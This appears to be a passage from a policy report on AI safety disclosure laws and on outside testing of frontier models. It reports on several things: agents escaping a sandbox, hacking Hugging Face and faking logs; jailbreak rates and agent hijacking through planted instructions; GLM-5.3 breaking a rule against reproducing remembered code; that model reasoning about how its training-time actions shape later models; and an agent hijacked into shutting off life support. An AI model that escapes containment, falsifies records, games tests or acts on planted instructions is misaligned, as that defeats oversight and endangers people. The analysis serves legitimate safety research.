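| Alibaba | D- (0.87) | Did not sign | Middle group |
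| xAI | F (0.65) | Did not sign | 14 |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | Did not sign | Middle group |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | Did not sign | Bottom group (average 15) |
| Microsoft | Not graded | 73% | Not scored |
| IBM | Not graded | 53% | 95 |

The White House study does not cover the five companies that do worst in the AI Safety Index, because none of them made the commitments. IBM's results varied widely with the questions asked. It disclosed far more about its model than any other developer, but published evidence for only about half of what it had promised the White House. Neither result shows whether IBM's models are safer than OpenAI's.

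### What a score measures

Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) scores 13 companies on transparency. Seven wrote their own transparency reports for the index, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six, including xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. The companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher. They may have had more to disclose, or their reports may have made the information easier to find.

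A low score can also be out of date. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reported that xAI shares no information about its models' risks or the steps it takes to reduce them. The index it describes scored Grok 3, but by the time the index came out in December 2025, xAI had published model cards for Grok 4 and two later versions. The Future of Life Institute based its assessment on the Grok 4.1 card from November 2025, although a card for Grok 4.20 had been out since April. Readers can learn little from these scores about what the company, now SpaceXAI, has published since.

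xAI received a failing grade in the AI Safety Index, but it didn't necessarily publish less than every company ranked above it. It did at least as well as Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud on risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. It ranked below both largely because of the Current Harms domain, where reviewers cited reports that people had used Grok to make sexual images of others, including minors. The Institute had just added indicators for serious incidents and military work to that domain. Judging by the grades in the other domains, all three companies would score between about 0.6 and 0.8 without Current Harms, too close to rank.

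That harm is a good reason to mark xAI down, but it is a different kind of evidence from a missing document. The separate domain grades are more useful than the overall grade for judging disclosure.

The grades also depend on the choice of reviewers. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the Institute has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic risk, and several of its reviewers share its concerns. One indicator records whether a company has endorsed a public call to prohibit superintelligence, and another records whether it answered the Institute's own survey. The Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how far the reviewers disagreed. But it publishes the evidence they used, so readers who reject the grades can still check, for example, whether Mistral has a safety framework.

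Mistral told Axios that the index penalizes open-weight models like its own, because businesses that use them can add their own safety controls and outsiders can examine the models directly. Those are real advantages, but an open-weight developer can publish a framework and test results as easily as any other company. It arguably has more reason to test before release, since it can't recall the weights afterwards. IBM and AI21 Labs, which also release their models' weights, were among the three highest scorers in the transparency index.

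Chinese companies have a better excuse for some of the gaps. The Institute acknowledges that they may make fewer voluntary commitments partly because they answer to regulators instead, so it gave its reviewers a summary of Chinese law. However, it found no binding national rule in China that explicitly addresses frontier risks such as help with biological weapons. The security assessments these companies file privately are therefore unlikely to contain the missing tests.

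A more basic limit of all these studies is that they rely on what developers publish. The Institute writes that it cannot verify companies' claims and "must assume official reports are truthful". Such a study would credit a developer for publishing invented test results but not for careful testing it kept private. In the 1981 disclosure models, silence is strong evidence of bad results only under conditions that AI developers rarely meet.

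### Weakened pledges

A safety framework includes promises about what a developer will do in the future, and outsiders can check whether the developer later changes them. The Institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models approached certain danger thresholds.

Anthropic's change drew the most criticism. METR's comparison used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy and counted it among the eight that gave conditions for halting development. According to the Institute, version 3.0 replaced Anthropic's commitment to pause on its own with a commitment to consider pausing, depending on what its competitors do. OpenAI has reserved the option to adjust its requirements in response to competitors. The reviewers judged that Google DeepMind had in effect voided its earlier pause commitments, and that Meta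 had also backslid.

The companies argue that if one careful developer stops and the others continue, it may lose its influence over the technology without making anyone safer. Anthropic and OpenAI have both said they support having the option of a slowdown or pause, provided that other leading companies, including Chinese ones, stop at the same time under terms that everyone can verify. The reviewers replied that when every company waits for the others, none has a reason to go first, and standards fall at all of them.

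The conditional pledge is also harder to check. Under the old kind, an outsider who learned that a model had crossed the threshold could ask whether the company had stopped. Now the company can justify continuing by saying that its competitors hadn't stopped either, and an outsider would need to know what was happening inside several companies to dispute that.

Outsiders can tell that a company has weakened a policy only if the company published it. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud have no framework to weaken, but that doesn't make them more reliable than Anthropic. Anyone who uses a framework to judge a release needs the version in force on the release date. Zhu found that developers often leave significant changes out of their revision notes, so keeping a dated copy is safer than trusting the current page.

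## What regulators can compel a developer to disclose

Governments can demand a developer's private documents, and some can also demand the model. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. The European Union's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Laws in New York and Illinois start to apply in 2027. The US government has no comparable statute but has obtained early access to models in other ways. China has required companies to file security assessments of their chatbots since 2023.

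| Rules | Who must comply | What they publish | What they hand over privately | Can officials test or inspect? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Developers above 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in revenue | Safety framework; a report with each model | Summaries of risk from internal use; incident reports | No | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York and Illinois | As in California | Much the same | Incident reports, within 72 hours | Illinois requires a yearly private audit from 2028 | Similar to California's |
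| European Union | Developers above 10²⁵ operations with a model on the EU market | A summary of training data; safety summaries only where necessary | Framework, model reports, incident reports, documents on request | Yes | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| US government | Developers of the most capable models, if they agree | Nothing | The model, up to 30 days before release | By agreement | None for refusing, but it has used export controls |
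| China | Companies that offer generative AI to the public in China | A filing number | Security assessment and details of the algorithm | Yes | Warnings, fines under other laws, suspension of the service |

### California's SB 53

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. About 30,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of their top speed would take roughly a hundred days to perform that many operations. A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, and most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers. Carnegie Endowment (2025) says the thresholds are meant to cover the riskiest models and spare smaller companies.

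The law deals only with catastrophic risk. The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines this as a foreseeable risk that one incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also contribute by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The definition therefore excludes a model that helps a human hacker, although developers commonly test for that danger.

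A large developer must write a safety framework, publish it and comply with it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous abilities, the use of outside assessors and the risks of models in internal use. But the act sets no standard for any of them, and thresholds as loose as xAI's would satisfy it. If the developer materially changes the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

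By the time it releases a new model, a large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as this report. The developer does not have to identify the version it tested, date the tests, describe the elicitation or list every run, though these are most of the records that would support a claim of internal testing. A frontier developer with less revenue only has to give basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses.

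The rule on false statements is more useful to outsiders who want to rely on such a claim. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about their compliance with their own frameworks. The rule exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that announced tests it had never run would break this rule, but the state would need an insider's evidence or the company's records to show it. The act gives officials no power to test a model or inspect a company.

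Every three months, large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state's public records law does not apply to these filings, so the public will get only an anonymized yearly summary of the incidents, starting in 2027.

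Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, which cannot exceed $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2% of revenue for a company at the revenue threshold, and a much smaller share for the leading developers. The penalties apply only to large developers, so a frontier developer with little revenue that hides an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under the act.

An earlier version of the bill was stricter. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), amendments to meet opponents' concerns removed independent audits that would have started in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million and cut the maximum fine from $10 million. They also made the assessments of internally used models confidential and narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, a change that mattered within a year.

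### Complaints and a lawsuit in 2026

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. OpenAI had rated its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex "high" risk for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. OpenAI's framework calls for extra safeguards against deception and sabotage by such models, and the Midas Project saw no sign that OpenAI had put them in place before release.

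OpenAI replied that the safeguards are necessary only if a model can also work independently for long periods, and that it believed this model could not. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and acknowledged that it has no definitive test for such autonomy, only proxies. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The Midas Project could make its case only because OpenAI had published a framework and SB 53 had made it binding. But the dispute depends on how an unclear passage is read and on tests that outsiders have seen only in summary.

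The act required disclosure by the launch of Grok 4.5, but SpaceXAI's model card is dated six days later. The company would still have complied if it had posted an earlier version of the card, or the required summary, somewhere else. Zhu also found no published account of the June 2026 changes to the company's framework, although the act requires a justification for material changes. The company may have posted one later.

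In July, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had escaped from an isolated test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. The agents were trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that about 700 agents joined the attack and that some faked parts of their activity logs. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services testified that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

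Most of the act's categories did not apply because they require death, injury or a realized catastrophe. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. It makes an exception for evaluations designed to elicit that behavior, but OpenAI was testing hacking, so the exception may not have applied. However, the deception must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", and the developer makes that judgment first. If it decides that the risk has not increased, it files nothing, and the state may never learn of the deception. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

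California then used powers much older than SB 53. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). A coalition of 15 states also demanded transparency from the company (Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

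On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI. The California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) summarizes the allegation that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) describes claims that the company is a public nuisance and that its safety promises are deceptive, but no claims under SB 53. Bonta wants a court to order changes to how OpenAI operates and take any profits from the risky practices, which could cost the company far more than SB 53's fines. OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has found, and that it has published detailed technical and independent reports since the hack.

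California is also adding to its rules. In August, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53, which the company had once opposed (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered new safety rules that revive parts of SB 1047, a tougher bill he had vetoed in 2024, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Further steps towards mandatory standards and oversight followed in November (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

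Newsom also signed two laws on AI auditors in September. One sets criteria for designating independent verification organizations, and the other creates a registry by 2029 and bars unregistered people from doing certain audits (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026). These laws regulate auditors, but SB 53 still doesn't require developers to hire one.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition of amendments that dropped the ban, cut the fines to $1 million and $3 million, and brought the act close to California's SB 53. METR compared the frontier laws in July 2026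 and noted that New York's differs from California's mainly in requiring a more detailed framework and in giving developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days.

Illinois's SB 315 has the same reporting deadline and adds an independent audit. From 2028, every large developer must hire an auditor each year and supply all the materials reasonably needed for the audit. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, and its fee must not depend on its findings. The auditor must report whether the developer substantially complied with the act's framework requirements and explain any material deviations. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

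This audit should be able to catch a developer that reported a test it never ran, because the auditor can ask for records that SB 53 doesn't require the company to disclose. But as METR points out, the auditor checks whether the developer followed its procedures and does not judge whether the models are safe. A developer with a weak framework could therefore pass every year.

### The European Union

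The EU's AI Act has the widest reach of these laws and gives officials the most power. Its threshold for "systemic risk", 10²⁵ operations, is a tenth of California's, and the Act has no revenue test. The AI Office can exempt a model above the threshold or include one below it. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out how developers can comply, and companies that sign it get a clearer route to compliance.

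Signatories to the Code write a safety framework and give it to the AI Office. Before they put a model on the European market, they submit a report that describes its abilities and safeguards and justifies why the remaining risk is acceptable. They must normally bring in independent evaluators for each new model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe enough. The Code recommends giving evaluators at least twenty business days of access and, where security permits, a version with minimal safeguards. Deadlines for reporting serious incidents range from two to fifteen days, with five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. That category fits the Hugging Face hack much better than anything in SB 53, but the Code covers only models bound for the European market.

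Under Articles 91 to 93 of the act, the AI Office can demand further documents from a developer, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and restrict or recall a model. It can also require access to the model through an interface or other technical means, including source code. A company that refuses or supplies misleading information can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover.

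The European public sees little of this material. Developers must publish a summary of their training data, but the Code requires them to publish summaries of the framework and the model report only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. Mistral, for example, was on the European Commission's first list of signatories in August 2025, so for any model with systemic risk it has promised the AI Office the kind of framework that the Future of Life Institute could not find in public.

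OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon also signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, Meta refused, and the first list of signatories included no Chinese developer. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the act and show by other means that it does. In guidelines quoted in *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), the Commission warns that such companies may face more requests for information and for access to evaluate their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they comply.

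The powers are new, and developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. This grace period covers Grok 4, which came out three and a half weeks before the 2025 cutoff.

### Federal access in the United States

The US government obtained access to unreleased models in 2026, although no statute required developers to provide it. An executive order in June called for a voluntary framework for agencies to examine the most capable models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

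Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. A developer deciding whether to volunteer its next model knows what happened to Anthropic, so the arrangement is less voluntary than the order suggests. It may also give officials better evidence than SB 53 does, because they can examine the model instead of relying on a summary.

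The Trump administration was still withholding details of its AI testing framework in November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell which dangers the government tests for or what result would delay a release. When a model comes out after a government review, they don't know whether it passed a demanding test, an easy one, or no test at all.

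### China

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China, but not to research or to models that a company uses only internally. If a service could influence public opinion, the provider must complete a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the internet regulator. Officials can inspect the service, and the provider must then explain its training data and algorithms and give technical help. Officials can also issue warnings, order corrections and suspend the service.

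*Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024), a technical standard, describes the assessment. The company prepares at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, from subversion of the state to discrimination and breaches of privacy. The model must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample of at least 1,000 questions. It must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer. A similar national standard replaced this one in November 2025.

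Officials also test models themselves. The Financial Times reported in *China deploys censors to create socialist AI* (2024) that they put batches of questions, many on politically sensitive subjects, to models from companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Moonshot. The state may therefore know a good deal about how these models answer, but the tests are mainly about content. The 31 risks do not specifically include help with biological weapons or loss of control. The public list of approved services gives the company's name and a filing number, but no scores.

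### Three developers under the same rules

SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, is an example of a US company with a thin safety framework. The other two cases are a Chinese open-weight developer, such as DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud, and a laboratory with no product and little revenue, which Safe Superintelligence appears to be.

| Rules | SpaceXAI | Chinese open-weight developer | Laboratory with no product |
|---|---|---|---|
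| California | Framework, model reports, quarterly summaries, incident reports | The same, if it passes both thresholds | Incident reports, with no fine for failing to file |
| New York and Illinois | Much the same from 2027, and a yearly audit in Illinois from 2028 | The same, on the same condition | No framework or audit |
| European Union | Framework, model reports, incident reports, documents and access on request | Equivalent evidence, if it passes the threshold and offers the model in the EU | Nothing until it prepares to enter the EU market |
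| US government | Early access, if it agrees | Probably nothing before release | Nothing, unless it volunteers |
| China | Nothing, unless it offers a service there | Security assessment and algorithm filing for its chatbot | Nothing |

California could fine SpaceXAI for releasing a model that exceeds the company's own limit of 1 forbidden answer in 20, but not for choosing such a loose limit. It would also be hard to punish the company for skipping a procedure that, under its framework, it "may utilize". A framework that satisfies California could still fail in Europe, where the company has to persuade the AI Office that the remaining risk is acceptable, and the AI Office can test the model if it is not persuaded.

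Whether a Chinese developer falls under these laws depends mostly on how much computation it uses to train its models. DeepSeek reported in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) that the model uses 37 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (word fragments). Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the total is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU's threshold and about a thirtieth of California's. Newer models may well exceed one or both thresholds, but outsiders can make this estimate only if the developer publishes the figures, so the laws are harder to apply to developers that disclose little.

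SB 53 has no exemption for foreign companies, though California might struggle to collect a fine from one with no business there. The law's revenue test counts affiliates' revenue, so Alibaba Cloud would easily meet the threshold. Regulators can test open-weight models without the developer's help, as US government testers have done with DeepSeek's, but ordering a recall of published weights would achieve little.

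A laboratory with no product escapes nearly all of SB 53's disclosure requirements. The law requires a transparency report only when a developer deploys a model, which means making it available to others for use. The duty to assess internal use applies only to large developers, those above a revenue threshold. Even if the laboratory trained the most capable model in the world, California would learn of it only after a critical safety incident, and only if the laboratory chose to report the incident. An established company's secret project is less likely to escape, because revenue from its other products, or from a parent company, counts towards the threshold.

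### For and against mandates

The main argument for compulsory disclosure is that the companies with the most to disclose may be the least willing to do so. According to SB 53's findings, not all developers report consistently or in enough detail. A common rule also stops a careless company from saving money by skipping work that its rivals do. Anthropic supported SB 53 before it passed, and OpenAI has since called for mandatory national safety requirements based on capability. Both can afford the paperwork more easily than a new competitor can, though SB 53's revenue threshold spares most new competitors the cost.

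A mandate can also make a developer's silence more informative. If every developer had to disclose whether it had tested, those with bad results could no longer pretend they hadn't tested. SB 53 partly does this for large developers, because a missing report is now itself a violation.

Opponents argue that disclosure can destroy valuable secrets. In December 2025, xAI sued California over a different law, which requires companies to describe their training data, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). xAI also argues that the law is unconstitutional. The Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly advocacy group, joined a brief defending the law on appeal and warned that the outcome could affect transparency rules across the country. The trade-secret argument is weaker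 against SB 53, which lets developers redact secrets from their public documents if they describe and justify the redactions. Developers must keep the unredacted text for five years, so an investigator with a subpoena could still read it.

Industry groups also object to having different rules in every state. The Business Software Alliance opposed California's auditor laws for this reason, and Representative Ro Khanna, who opposed SB 1047, told Mission Local that the federal government should regulate AI instead of the states. So far the burden of these differences looks modest. The three state laws have nearly the same thresholds and definitions, and a company that reports every incident within 72 hours will usually meet all three deadlines.

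I find a different objection more serious: a law that punishes developers for breaking their own promises gives them a reason to promise less.

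## What outsiders learn by testing released models

Governments, nonprofits, security companies and rival developers all test released models, which they can do even when the developer has made few promises they could check. How much they learn depends mostly on whether the developer has released the model's weights. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot, three Chinese companies that publish little about safety, have released the weights of leading models, while SpaceXAI sells Grok as a closed product.

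### Open weights and closed products

A tester who downloads a model's weights knows exactly which version they are testing, and another laboratory can repeat the work on the same version a year later. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes open weights as a dependable base that providers "can’t change or deprecate", and adds that some safety research needs them. The tester can also read the reasoning that the model writes before it answers, whereas SpaceXAI guards Grok's reasoning.

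Models learn to refuse harmful requests late in training, so a modest amount of retraining can remove an open-weight model's safeguards. Some testers also train the model on the dangerous subject itself, to see how bad the worst case is. OpenAI did this to its open-weight model gpt-oss before releasing it in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) reported that even after this training, gpt-oss was less capable than OpenAI's closed model o3.

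With a closed product, the tester has only black-box access, and the company can change the system prompt, the filters or the model at any time without telling anyone. Any score from before xAI changed Grok 4's prompts applies to a version that no longer exists and that nobody outside the company can restore. The company also sees the tester's requests, which look just like an attacker's, and it can close the account.

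Outsiders who test a closed product get what customers get, but this is less certain when they test downloaded weights. For its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and ran them on its own servers. It never queried Z.ai's own service, and it warned that the service might give different results, especially on safeguards. To get closer to the real product, CAISI used a compressed version of the weights that Z.ai seems to serve to users. It also reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that its set-up worked.

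### DeepSeek and its successors

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which calls it CAISSI in its newest notices. CAISI published its first large study of a Chinese developer in September 2025. It used 19 benchmarks to compare three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

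The differences in security were much larger. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely to follow the planted instructions as agents built on the American models. In these simulated tests, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and handed over users' passwords.

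CAISI has an interest in the outcome. A White House plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models, and its announcement quoted the Secretary of Commerce as saying the report makes clear that "American AI dominates". Readers therefore have reason to ignore the slogans and look at the report's numbers, some of which others can check because the DeepSeek weights are public.

The 2025 figures are now mainly of historical interest. In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks and found it the most capable Chinese model up to then. It scored 74% on SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of fixing software, compared with 81% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a software test that CAISI keeps private, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. A model can do well on a public test partly because the questions were in its training data, so the private test is probably the better guide.

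V4 Pro's safeguards were no better than its predecessors'. In May, the research nonprofit FAR.AI published *Security Stress Test* (2026), which reported that attackers with little skill got past the safeguards 98% to 100% of the time, on subjects including chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. One working jailbreak had been public since the previous model and needed no changes.

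That last finding is almost evidence about the company, because DeepSeek could easily have tried a known public attack on its new model before release. It may never have done so, or it may have tried the attack and then either released the model anyway or attempted a repair that failed. These three explanations reflect very differently on DeepSeek, but outsiders can't determine which is true by testing the model.

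### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

When Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, it published no results on hacking ability, safeguards or resistance to hijacking. CAISI supplied some such results three weeks later. The table shows CAISI's main ability scores as percentages. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 are Anthropic models.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
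| ExploitBench (turning known browser flaws into working attacks) | 21.4 | Not tested | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 39.3 | 32 (estimated) | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (private software test) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (public software test) | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |

Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it well below even the older Opus 4.6 on a private test. So outside testing can correct a developer's exaggerated claims about its model's ability, as well as claims that play down the danger.

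How often GLM-5.2 refused hacking requests depended on how CAISI asked. It refused most of the 30 requests that CAISI wrote with an openly malicious purpose, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But when CAISI gave it ten tasks from ExploitBench, which call for a working attack but don't mention a victim, it refused none. A developer that reported only the first test could truthfully have said that its model refuses most malicious hacking requests.

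GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking fairly well. None of 31 public attacks succeeded, and it withstood more rounds of automated attack than the other open-weight models, though fewer than the closed American ones. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than the American models.

CAISI tested the American models' safeguards with the companies' filters switched on, as customers get them, but tested GLM-5.2 without added filters, as people get it when they run it themselves. That choice is reasonable, but it means part of the gap comes from the filters rather than the models. CAISI also left GLM-5.2's trained refusals in place. Since anyone with the weights can remove them, it described its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. The biology test measured whether the model answered and in how much detail, but not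 whether the answers were correct.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows how quickly governments can now test a released model. Moonshot released K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, UK AISI and CAISI could run only some of their tests. K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, above GLM-5.2, but it never ran code of the attacker's choice on the target, which is the most serious result. The strongest models did so on about 20 of the 41 tasks. CAISI had called an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, the most capable Chinese model when it evaluated it in November 2025, but K3 is now the model to judge Moonshot by.

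The two institutes also had K3 attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, a 32-step task that would take a human expert around 20 hours. On average, K3 got to step 17, GLM-5.2 to step 11 and the best American models to step 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts, which shows that it can take over a small, badly defended network if given a way in. If its true success rate is 10%, testers who stopped after five attempts would have had a 59% chance of seeing no successes (0.9⁵) and might have concluded that K3 couldn't complete the attack. But the simulated network had no defenders or alarms, so the success doesn't show that K3 could do the same to a well-run company.

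### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. It warned that the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that only verified users would get the most sensitive hacking functions. They also quoted an observer who believed that no Chinese laboratory had previously given safety as its public reason for delaying a release of weights.

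Outsiders could examine GLM-5.3 once its weights were public. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) described tests of the official version by the security company Irregular, which gave it 13 attack scenarios based on real incidents. The model refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model.

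In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same attacks failed against Anthropic's Claude models with their safeguards on. That comparison warrants some suspicion, because all five researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, and sells Claude partly on its safety. The GLM-5.3 result is easier to check, since anyone can download the model and test it.

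Fasano and colleagues cite a September CAISI assessment that ranked GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking. In October, Japan's AI Safety Institute rated the model's ability to write attack code at more than twice its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

Together these studies show that GLM-5.3's safeguards are weak, but Z.ai may still have improved them during the two-week delay. To find out, a tester would need the version from before the delay, and Z.ai published only the later one. A rule about verified users also can't restrict people who run the weights on their own computers.

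In a separate exercise, Irregular hid flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular reviewed, the model had relied at least partly on code it remembered from training. The score may therefore overstate the model's skill, because comparing altered code with a remembered original is much easier than finding a flaw in unfamiliar code. When Irregular forbade the model to reproduce code from memory, it repeatedly did so anyway and got the right answers, so a tester who checked only the answers would have counted those runs as successes.

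Apollo Research, a laboratory that studies deception by AI models, read transcripts of ordinary tests of GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that the model occasionally reasoned in writing that its answers might go into training data and so change how later models behave. It took this into account when deciding what to do, although nothing in the tests mentioned training. A model with bad aims could use the same reasoning to behave well during training and so keep those aims. In Apollo's examples, GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developer wanted.

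An outsider could hardly have discovered this without seeing the reasoning, because the model's actions alone might have looked ordinary. Højmark and Newman guess that the habit grew out of the model's efforts to work out what its graders would reward. Outsiders can't check that guess even with the full weights, because the finished weights contain no record of how the model changed during training. Z.ai would have to supply the earlier versions and the training transcripts.

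### Grok

There is less independent evidence on Grok. Two studies from 2026 have replaced Microsoft's earlier warning about Grok 4 as the best guide to the current product.

For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI tested four models under identical conditions to measure how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably into helping with a chemical, biological or cyber attack. Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for less than $300, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the testing. Cost is a sensible measure because probably no safeguard can resist every attacker, and the price of a successful attack distinguishes weak safeguards from strong ones.

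SpaceXAI's own figures gave little sign of the weakness FAR.AI found. The company reported that Grok 4.5 gave forbidden help in only 1.5% of cases on the StrongREJECT benchmark. Both results can be correct, because a developer can train a model against a fixed set of public attacks, while FAR.AI's testers were looking for any attack that worked. FAR.AI published its result on 29 July, and SpaceXAI released Grok 4.6 two weeks later. Testers have to repeat their work on each new version to find out whether the weakness is still there.

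*Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026) tested whether AI agents in charge of simulated life support could be tricked into switching it off. Newer GPT models almost never began the shutdown. Grok 4.7 had become more resistant to some forms of the attack, but mostly ones that had seldom worked before. When the attack came through a channel the agent had reason to trust, Grok 4.7 cut off life support in every episode. SpaceXAI had announced record scores for the same model on two tests of whether a model refuses users who want to do harm. In this study, the agent's task was harmless and someone other than the user corrupted it, which those tests don't cover.

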